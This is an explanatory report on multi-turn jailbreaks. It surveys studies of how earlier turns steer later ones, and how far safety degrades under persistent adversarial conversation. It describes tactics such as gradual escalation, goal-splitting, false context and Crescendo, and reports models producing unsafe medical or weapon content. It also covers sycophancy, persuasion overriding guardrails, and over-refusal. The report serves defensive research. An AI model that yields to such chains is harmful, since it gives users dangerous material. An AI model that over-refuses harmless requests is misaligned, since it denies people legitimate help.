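# Coherence and safety in language models: whether multi-turn manipulation can be stopped without making conversation worse

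## What coherence and safety mean in a conversation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to hold a conversation, which requires keeping to the subject and building on what they have already written, and to refuse harmful requests. These aims can conflict. If the model would refuse a direct question, a user can sometimes get the answer through a series of small steps, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next one. Whether developers can stop this without making ordinary conversation worse depends in part on what counts as coherence and safety.

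### How a model writes a reply

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, treats this as the main thing to understand about chat models: they all continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat.

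Before a model responds in a conversation, software joins the messages into one long text, with special markers where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* illustrates this with a short chat in which a user says hello, the assistant offers help, and the user mentions looking for a new pair of shoes. The model receives all three messages as a single marked-up text that ends where the assistant's second reply should start, and it writes that reply by continuing the text.

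Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, give the formal version. Call the user's messages q₁, q₂, … and the model's replies r₁, r₂, …. Before it writes reply number t, the model has the history

hₜ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ)

and it draws rₜ from a probability distribution that depends on hₜ. Since the reply consists of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, its probability is a product:

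P(rₜ | hₜ) = P(y₁ | hₜ) × P(y₂ | hₜ, y₁) × P(y₃ | hₜ, y₁, y₂) × …

The model's earlier replies sit inside hₜ, next to the user's messages, and they affect the next token in the same way as the half-written reply does. The context is all the text that the model conditions on when it writes, its own earlier replies included. A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the model. (Li and colleagues give a message and its reply the same number, so a conversation of ten turns in one paper may be twice as long as in another.)

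For a plain chat model, the context is also the only record of the conversation, because the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one message to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, explains that the service keeps no history by default, so the developer's software sends the whole conversation with every request. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes instead.) Developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model's only evidence of what it said earlier is therefore text labelled as its own, and whoever controls that text can change it. Contexts also have a maximum length, so in very long conversations the software has to cut or summarise old turns.

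Including a model's own earlier replies in its context is a design choice, which Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They took real conversations, had four models write the next reply from the full history or a reduced one, and had another model compare the results in pairs. Replacing every earlier assistant reply with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and the new replies stayed on topic about as well. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made the replies substantially worse. Part of the explanation is that 36.4% of the user messages made sense without any history, and part is that old replies can cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code using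 an alternative method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting that belonged to UMAP and introduced a bug, but without that reply it wrote correct code. The results suggest that chat models rely on their own past replies more than good conversation requires, but they provide little evidence about manipulation, because the conversations were ordinary and the judge was itself a language model.

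### Three senses of coherence

Coherence is, broadly, how well a reply fits the conversation so far. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a safeguard may damage one without affecting the others.

Text is fluent when, taken by itself, it is grammatical, readable, and free of loops and gibberish. The "coherence score" in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) measures this kind of fluency. The judge reads only the assistant's side, and a fluent passage earns full marks even if it has nothing to do with what the user said. A separate score covers relevance. The rubric in *Model vs. User* (2026) mixes fluency with other qualities, combining grammar, natural language use, clear links between sentences, and internal consistency into one score from 1 to 100. If that score drops, the model could have begun to repeat itself or its argument could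 be no longer consistent, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

Topical continuity means staying on the subject and answering what the other party said. The rubric in *Style Amnesia* (2025), another study of speech models, gives the lowest mark to replies unrelated to the other speaker and the highest to replies that respond closely and move the conversation on. *MT-PingEval* (2026) measures something similar without relying on a judge's overall impression. It uses Centering Theory, a linguistic account of how the thing people are talking about persists or shifts from one utterance to the next, and computes a score from those shifts. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test for coding assistants, distinguishes local coherence, where each reply follows from the messages before it, from global coherence, where the replies together lead towards solving the user's task. An assistant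 whose replies follow from the conversation but make no progress on the task is only locally coherent.

Self-consistency is agreement between a reply and what the model itself said or did earlier in the conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) calls this "self-coherence" and gives an example in which a model tells a user to register a new e-reader after connecting it to wifi. Several messages later, the user says the wifi is working and all that's left is to choose a book. Most leading models at the time agreed, contradicting their earlier, correct advice. Self-consistency would have protected the user in this case, but it can also cause harm, as the example of a shop's refund desk shows.

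Suppose a shop's assistant bot is told to give refunds only within thirty days, for unused goods, with a receipt. The bot states this rule in its first reply. A customer then asks to return a kettle bought thirty-two days ago, and the bot overlooks the two extra days. Next the customer asks about a toaster bought forty-five days ago, with a bank statement instead of a receipt. Having just made one exception, the bot makes another. It then refunds a worn coat bought four months ago. Finally, the customer asks for a full refund on a television after two years of use, with no proof of purchase. If this had been the first request, the bot would have quoted the rule and declined.

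The bot can now grant the refund and point to the earlier exceptions. That reply would be fluent, on topic and consistent with its recent conduct, but wrong. It can instead explain that the earlier refunds went beyond the rule, that it cannot extend them to the television, and that the manufacturer's warranty may still apply. This reply breaks with what the bot did in the previous three, but it is just as fluent, answers the question and is open about the change. The bot could also decline in worse ways, by denying that it ever made an exception, which would be inconsistent and false, or by talking about opening hours, which would be off topic. Self-consistency is the only kind of coherence it has to give up, and only in part, because the refusal agrees with the rule in its first reply. Once the bot had refunded the kettle, no answer about the television could agree with everything it had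 said and done.

So a general score for self-consistency is a poor guide to whether a model is behaving well. The e-reader assistant should have stuck to what it said earlier because it was right, but the refund bot should have departed from its recent replies, which were wrong.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and manipulation chains

Safety training teaches a language model not to produce harmful text, usually after the model has learned to write. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. In another, Constitutional AI, a model does part of the raters' work by judging answers against a written list of principles. A model trained in these ways will often refuse a harmful request, but it can also respond safely without refusing. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan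 and Biswas, 2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance (the model helps and does no harm) and unsafe compliance. A reply that gives general safety information instead of answering a dangerous question could count as safe compliance.

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce output its safety training should have prevented. Some jailbreaks fit in a single message, but a manipulation chain takes several. Each user turn is acceptable or nearly so, and together they lead the model to give an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a harmful objective spread over a series of apparently benign turns. The television request is a chain with low stakes. In the cases that concern safety researchers, the last answer might be dangerous medical advice or information about building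 a weapon.

Chains exploit a gap in how developers train and test models. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety procedures work with short, single prompts, whereas in a real conversation the model's earlier concessions stay in the context and may make the next one more likely. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) call it a carryover effect when a behaviour becomes more likely in later turns once it has occurred. They find this for refusals as well as errors, so the effect is not harmful in itself. Breaking a chain means stopping its progress at some turn, whatever came before, and either the model or a separate safeguard can do this.

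In this report, manipulation means users manipulating models. Separate research studies models that manipulate users, a problem that needs different measurements and remedies. For example, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies.

A model that refuses more will break more chains, but it will also turn away people who meant no harm. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It typically happens when a question looks like a dangerous one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a character in the video game Call of Duty. In longer conversations, earlier messages can also cause it. For example, after the kettle, the toaster and the coat, the refund customer might ask to return an unused lamp bought last week, with the receipt. The rule plainly covers the lamp, so a bot that declines because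 the whole conversation has made it suspicious is over-refusing. It would have accepted the same request as an opening message. Miah and colleagues complain that existing defences against chains often achieve safety by over-refusing. They have some interest in saying so because they are presenting a rival defence, but the risk is clear enough.

### The question in testable form

Experiments could measure how much coherence and helpfulness a model must give up to keep its rate of harmful answers at a fixed level.

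Each part of that needs a measure. Al Hasan and Biswas provide two for single messages. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic one. They insist on reporting both because a model can do badly on both at once. Of the 21 openly available models they audited, one refused 40.70% of the benign prompts in a set of borderline questions and still complied with 11.70% of the toxic ones, while another, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept both rates below 1%. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation. This is mildly encouraging, because it means a model can be safe on single messages without being unhelpful. But this result compares different models, and making a given model more cautious may still make it less helpful. The audit also didn't test prompts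 at the end of a chain.

For conversations, let H be the share of conversations with a manipulating user that end in a harmful answer. Let C be a coherence score, and let U be the share of harmless requests that the system answers usefully. Choose a limit α for H, say one conversation in a hundred. The safe coherence ceiling at α is then the highest coherence that any system s can have while it stays within the limit:

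C*(α) = max { C(s) : H(s) ≤ α }

Here, a system means a model and any safeguards around it. The loss from a safeguard is the difference in C and U when researchers run the same model with and without it.

Researchers should measure C on harmless conversations, because in a manipulation chain the safeguard is meant to break self-consistency, and that should not count as a loss. They should report the three senses of coherence separately, for the reason the refund bot illustrates. C also means little without U. A bot that answers every message with the same polite refusal would never give a harmful answer and would get the highest possible scores for fluency and self-consistency, but it would be of no use to anyone. H depends on who is attacking and for how long. A system may stay under one in a hundred against a fixed set of scripted conversations but go well over it against an adaptive attacker,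 who knows about the defence and changes approach in response.

"Safe coherence ceiling" is a working definition, and a search for the phrase found no source that defines or measures it. The closest phrase is "reliability ceiling," from *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026). That term refers to a limit on how reliably any model can perform a task given the information in its context, and is unrelated to harmful answers. Experiments can only show a minimum value for the safe coherence ceiling. If a system stays within the safety limit, then for the attackers tested, the ceiling is at least as high as that system's score. Showing that no system could do better would require a proof.

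## How earlier turns steer later ones

Once the refund bot had made one exception, it was more likely to make another. That example is invented, so it can't show how strong this effect is in real models, how long it lasts, or whether it comes from the model's own replies or the rest of the conversation. Researchers have mostly studied this without an attacker, by giving a model a series of questions or adding something to its context, then checking how its later answers change.

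### Measuring carryover

Simhi and colleagues built artificial conversations from existing question sets. To keep neighbouring questions on similar topics, they started with a random question and repeatedly added the unused question most similar to the last one. They took runs of consecutive questions from this ordering and put them to a model one at a time, leaving its earlier answers in the context. Each conversation opened with a ready-made exchange that demonstrated the right kind of answer, which for harmful requests was a refusal. For each model and question set, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, apparently counting a question and its answer as one turn. The main tests used the openly available models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

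They looked for refusal, for hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a trivia question) and for sycophancy, which means deferring to the user at the expense of the truth. For each answer they recorded only whether the behaviour was present or absent, so a whole conversation became a sequence of two states. They then treated the sequence as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current one. Four probabilities describe such a chain, and they form a 2×2 transition matrix, T. For SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the averages over the three models were:

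| | Next request: refuses | Next request: answers |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After an answer | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which here contains the two probabilities of staying in the same state. For SORRY-Bench it is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous state made no difference, the model would refuse with some probability p and answer with probability 1 − p whatever it had just done, so the trace would be p + (1 − p) = 1. A trace above 1 means the current state tends to persist.

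The trace also determines how fast the influence of the starting state fades. After one step, a model that began with a refusal is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 more likely to refuse than one that began with an answer, and 0.57 is also the trace minus 1. After two steps the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.52, a gap of 0.32, or 0.57². In general,

gap after n steps = (trace − 1)ⁿ

so after five steps the gap is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. By then the model refuses 78% of the time if it started with a refusal and 72% if it started with an answer.

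In real conversations, the next answer probably depends on more than the latest one. When Simhi and colleagues looked further back, the answers two and three steps earlier also had an effect, though a much smaller one. A run of refusals therefore predicts another refusal better than a single refusal does.

Their labels are rough because they detected refusals and sycophancy by searching for set phrases. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "unable" or even "don't", which a helpful answer could easily contain. They checked 900 answers by hand and found about 6.5% of the labels wrong. If such mistakes are random, they make persistence look weaker than it is.

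### History or similar questions

Refusal had the highest traces of the behaviours Simhi and colleagues tested, and the average over all six question sets was 1.31. But they deliberately put similar questions side by side, which makes a trace above 1 weaker evidence of carryover. A model that ignores history has a trace of 1 only if neighbouring questions are unrelated.

A hypothetical model with no memory refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about cooking. If it gets ten weapons questions followed by ten cooking questions, nine of its ten refusals are followed by another refusal, and each of its first nine answers is followed by another answer. The trace is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, even though no earlier turn affected a later one.

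Multi-turn manipulation works only if the conversation history changes how the model answers the same request. If refusals cluster only because similar questions do, the last request in a manipulation attempt would get the same refusal as it would at the start of a conversation.

Simhi and colleagues' central finding is that persistence almost disappears when they shuffle the questions so that the topic keeps changing. The average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. They may be right, in which case a model would be most exposed when a conversation flows naturally. But shuffling also breaks up the clusters of similar questions, which would lower the trace even in the memoryless model.

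Another of their tests comes closer to separating the explanations. They drew conversations from a pool of only 200 questions, so the same question came up many times, and compared the model's answers to it when the behaviour had just occurred with its answers when it hadn't. They ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column below shows the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, which is comparable to the trace.

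| Behaviour and question set | Trace, similar questions | Trace, shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
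| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

When the question was held fixed, a previous refusal raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. These figures come from one model, so they aren't strictly comparable with the three-model averages, but they suggest that most of the 57-point gap came from the questions. With a 17-point effect, the starting state's influence would drop to about 3% after two steps.

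Earlier turns can have a weak effect on average but a strong one on particular questions. Llama saw some questions more than once in the conversations on similar topics. It refused in one conversation and answered in another for 9.7% of those from SORRY-Bench and 16.4% of those from Do-Not-Answer. The model always picked the most probable token, so the difference must have come from the context rather than random sampling. Most harmful requests got the same treatment whatever came before, but for a minority the earlier turns determined whether the model answered, and a manipulative user needs only one such request.

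The fixed-question test also leaves unclear why a model that has refused once refuses again. A refusal usually follows an alarming request, and both stay in the context. The model may refuse again because it refused before (self-consistency) or because the user's earlier message makes the new one look suspicious. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the model's earlier reply while keeping the user's messages the same.

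### Inside the model

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carryover in the models' activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes at each layer and token. They took the activation at the first token of each answer, in a layer about 85% of the way through the model. They averaged these vectors separately for answers with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal, depending on the model and the question set, between 15 and 28 for sycophancy, and between 6 and 14 for hallucination.

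The combinations of model and question set with wider angles also tended to have higher traces. The rank correlation over the 18 combinations was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers found that when a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activation usually rotated through only part of the angle, 77% on average. They call this a geometric trap, in which the two states lie far apart and the activation still partly reflects the earlier one.

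The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that the angle causes the persistence. Shuffling the conversations left the angles about the same while the traces fell towards 1, which suggests that the angle isn't enough by itself. The angle may simply reflect how distinctly the model represents a behaviour. Refusing is fairly clear-cut, whereas wrong answers to trivia questions have many causes, and this difference could explain the order of the angles without reference to history. To test whether the angle is a cause, someone would have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour stops persisting.

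### When a refusal protects the model

Refusals carry over to later turns, as failures do, so self-consistency can also work against a manipulator. An early refusal gives the model a precedent for refusing again. A safeguard that weakened self-consistency in general could therefore remove some protection.

Simhi and colleagues could not check this on leading commercial models. They ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 but left out the refusal sets because the companies' filters might have blocked requests before the model answered. On the other behaviours, the traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Opus 4.5. Both models had their highest value when the user was right but unsure. When the user was confident but mistaken, Opus 4.5 showed no persistence.

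In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a persuasion technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The tests ran in August 2026 on nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The smaller request always asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which a model might reasonably give or decline. Its wording stayed the same in every condition and only the preceding exchange changed, so similarity between neighbouring requests cannot produce the effect.

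In one condition, five of the nine models became at least 11.8 percentage points less willing to answer the smaller request after they had just refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. This fits the idea that refusals persist. But Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing, by 16.8 and 10.7 points respectively.

When the refused request was a larger version of the same one, the models differed even more. Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when Jordan asked it directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan suggests that models continue the policy stated in their own last reply, so the result depends on what the refusal covered. A model can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself if it declined only to rank a whole class of institutions as a matter of objective fact, but not if it declined to judge them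 at all.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, since Jordan observed only the replies. Another result contradicts a simpler explanation of persistence, that giving one answer makes a model more likely to give another. After first answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine models became less willing to give the opinion, by 17.8 points on average.

How these effects bear on safety depends on the request. Jordan points out that a published specification for model behaviour tells models not to refuse to give a hedged opinion because of its topic, so a model that declines to give one because of an unrelated earlier refusal is arguably over-refusing. Jordan also used requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Making a larger request first and then retreating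 to one of these did not significantly increase compliance in any model, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to comply. The findings give little reason to think that an earlier refusal makes models more likely to provide dangerous material, although Jordan did not include the most harmful requests in this part of the experiment.

Jordan also cites other researchers' more direct estimate of the protection. In multilingual tests, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time in conversations where the model refused in its first reply. This comparison is observational. A model is more likely to refuse at the start when the request is blatant, and blatant requests tend to fail anyway.

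### Errors left in the context

The cleanest evidence that a model's own replies affect its later ones comes from arithmetic, where experimenters can rewrite the replies without changing anything else. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly.

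The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, choosing what share would be wrong. They marked each new step correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not count against the model again. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of past errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors but less accurate when it was full of them, so the length of the conversation wasn't the problem.

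One likely reason is that after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a more probable continuation of the text. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its context, and it is hard to stop the model from repeating errors without weakening this useful ability.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better. When Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why they did no harm. For models without the thinking mode, deleting old history also reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve it.

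Thinking does not always solve the problem, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and code. They gave each model problems either alone or with one or two incorrect drafts by other models, and told it to check each draft before solving the problem. The drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. The strongest models lost much less, with GPT-5 falling from 88.8% to 88.1%.

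Qwen3 models resisted old errors in the running-total task but not in this experiment. This may be because they could work out the running total without looking at their earlier replies, but here they had to read and judge a flawed solution to the current problem. A manipulation chain is probably more like this experiment, because each new request builds on the previous answer.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models borrow the structure of a wrong solution along with its details. They used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one into another. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong one were closer to it than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

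On most tasks, telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. When models had correctly judged the draft to be wrong themselves, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. If the same holds for harmful conversations, a model could identify its earlier concession as a mistake and still continue in the same direction. This is an extrapolation, because the drafts came from other models and contained only reasoning errors.

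One attempted remedy was to have the model filter the draft first, keeping only the steps it classified as correct and useful. On a set of science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58% without a draft, 36% with a wrong draft and 55% with a filtered one. Filtering at least doubled the computation, and on some tasks it recovered much less of the lost accuracy.

As the other remedy, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples taught it to reuse a draft it judged correct, and otherwise to ignore the draft and start again. On the ten competition problems, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached with no draft. But the trained model became noticeably worse at using correct drafts, even though the training had tried to preserve that skill.

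### Arguments and reading

A user can also steer a model by what they write, without getting it to make a concession first. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. By "belief" they mean the answer a model gives, not an inner state. They also measured behaviour by giving the model a practical task in which its action, such as booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

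In some tasks meant to change a model's position, two models from different companies debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases. The models' tendency to stick to their earlier positions was therefore often too weak to withstand an opposing argument.

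These percentages overstate how easily a model would abandon a typical refusal. The researchers chose safety questions on which one model complied and the other refused, so the set consisted of borderline cases. Some changes of position were also legitimate, since a model should be able to respond to a good argument, and moral dilemmas rarely have one right answer.

Actions and stated positions did not always change together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of debates but its behaviour in 40.0%. In the persuasion tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions moved within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. A safeguard that periodically asked a model for its position could therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

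Material with no persuasive purpose had smaller effects. The models answered survey questions about politics after reading long political texts or researching a topic online. Reading changed from 6.7% of answers for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4, generally in the direction of the text. Online research changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to research software, which keeps short excerpts and summaries rather than whole documents. If they are right, condensing old material reduces its influence on the model.

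The researchers also tested which parts of a text caused the shift. Blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question made no consistent difference to its size, and giving the models only the relevant sentences did not reliably reproduce it. The effect seems to come more from the text as a whole than from particular claims, although they picked the sentences by similarity of meaning and may have missed some that mattered. A filter that looks for individual suspicious sentences would be poorly suited to detecting this kind of influence.

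## How manipulation chains work, and how much is due to coherence

A model's tendency to agree with its earlier replies can help a manipulative user, but a manipulation chain may also succeed for simpler reasons. A user who keeps asking gets more chances, and a model may fail to recognise a harmful request that arrives in pieces. Both would happen even without this tendency, so a safeguard that only weakened it would not prevent them.

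### What a chain uses

Chains usually combine several tactics. The user may escalate gradually, with each request going slightly further than the last, as the refund customer did. The user may also split a goal into parts that look harmless separately, or give false context, such as a profession or purpose that would make the request legitimate if true. Another tactic is to build on the model's replies, so that the harmful material comes from the model and the user never has to name it. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies Crescendo, a well-known attack that combines escalation with references to the model's previous answers.

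These tactics depend on coherence in different ways. Building on earlier replies exploits the model's tendency to continue what it has written. False context works because a helpful model normally considers what users say about their situation. Splitting a goal works when the model doesn't connect the parts, so a model that kept better track of the whole conversation might resist it. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks, argues that multi-turn attacks exploit what makes chat models useful, their ability to accumulate context, infer what the user wants and act on it. That description is fair, but a model also needs to infer what the user wants in order to notice a manipulation chain.

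### How far safety falls

Salmani and Lewis measured what happens when a user persists for much longer than in most safety tests. They tested three openly available models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

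They counted depth in messages, starting from 0 for the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, they generated two alternatives for every message, which produced 2,048 conversations from one starting point. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Branching much further would have produced too many conversations to manage, so to reach depth 101 they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

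| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The models lost between 39 and 57 percentage points over their first six replies, and only another 16 to 23 over the next 45.

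Llama Guard labelled many of the simulated user's early messages unsafe, but after about depth 30 or 40 it labelled around half or more of the messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the model was responding to more than the latest message. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this interpretation, because a message that a classifier labels safe may still be a request to continue something harmful.

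Relying on a single classifier is the main limitation. Human reviewers or another classifier might label partial refusals or general medical information differently, and the hostile conversation around a reply may have influenced its label. Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is. Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have found the cause of the decline, because the length of the conversation, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together.

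Commercial models vary much more. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need it. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The attack success rates below are the shares of single prompts and of multi-turn attacks that succeeded against eight of the models.

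| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
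| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, although about a third of the single prompts worked on it. The tests weren't designed to find causes, but one likely reason is that the two columns measure different attacks. Many of the single prompts used templates, such as impersonation or paraphrase, and Cisco had included prompts that had worked before. A model could be weak against these templates and still resist persuasion in conversation. For the models that did worse over several turns, part of the increase may likewise come from the different attacks and not from the conversation.

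Success depended less on the type of multi-turn attack than on the model attacked. Average success ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, whereas within each type the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Crescendo was the least successful of the five types, although one might expect it to do best if self-consistency were the main weakness, because it deliberately uses the model's earlier answers. This is weak evidence against self-consistency as the main weakness, since the other types also take several turns and can benefit from earlier concessions.

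Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models that reason before answering are less affected by their earlier errors. But reasoning also helped Grok with single prompts, where there were no earlier replies to influence it. All these results are for models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product.

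### Repeated attempts

A user who asks ten times has ten chances to succeed. If every attempt has the same independent probability p of producing a harmful answer, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Coherence plays no part in the increase, since the user would have the same chance asking once in each of ten new conversations.

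Many comparisons between single prompts and conversations are therefore weak evidence about coherence. GPT-5.4's increase in the Cisco tests, from 2.74% to 24.68%, is about what ten independent attempts would produce. For Claude Opus 4.5, between five and six would be enough. These calculations are rough because the two tests used different attacks and Cisco's conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average, each counted separately. But they show that an increase as large as GPT-5.4's ninefold one can result from repeated attempts alone.

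The formula gives the most that repetition alone can achieve at a given average failure rate, because it assumes that all requests are equally likely to work. Suppose instead that a model always answers three harmful requests in a hundred and never answers the other 97. Its average failure rate is still 3%, but repeating each request ten times gains the user nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere between these cases.

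Salmani and Lewis's results are harder to explain by repetition. They report the share of replies that were safe at each depth, not the share of conversations that had produced a harmful answer by then. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the share of safe replies would be the same at depth 101 as at the start, but it fell by more than half for every model and request. Something in the conversations, whether the user's wording or the accumulated context, must have made later attempts more effective.

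*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) shows a different pattern. In 540 conversations of five exchanges each, one model tried to get another to write a persuasive essay against a scientific consensus. It had succeeded in 6% of conversations after one exchange, 22% after two, 26% after three and about 28% after five. A constant 6% chance per exchange would have given 27% after five, so repeated attempts could explain the total alone.

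Among conversations that had not yet produced an essay, the success rate rose from 6% in the first exchange to 17% in the second, then fell to 5% in the third. The rise suggests that the first exchange made the second attempt more effective, either because the attacker adapted or because the context influenced the model. The later drop is consistent with models complying on some topics and refusing on others. On Holocaust denial, the success rate stayed at or close to zero in every exchange.

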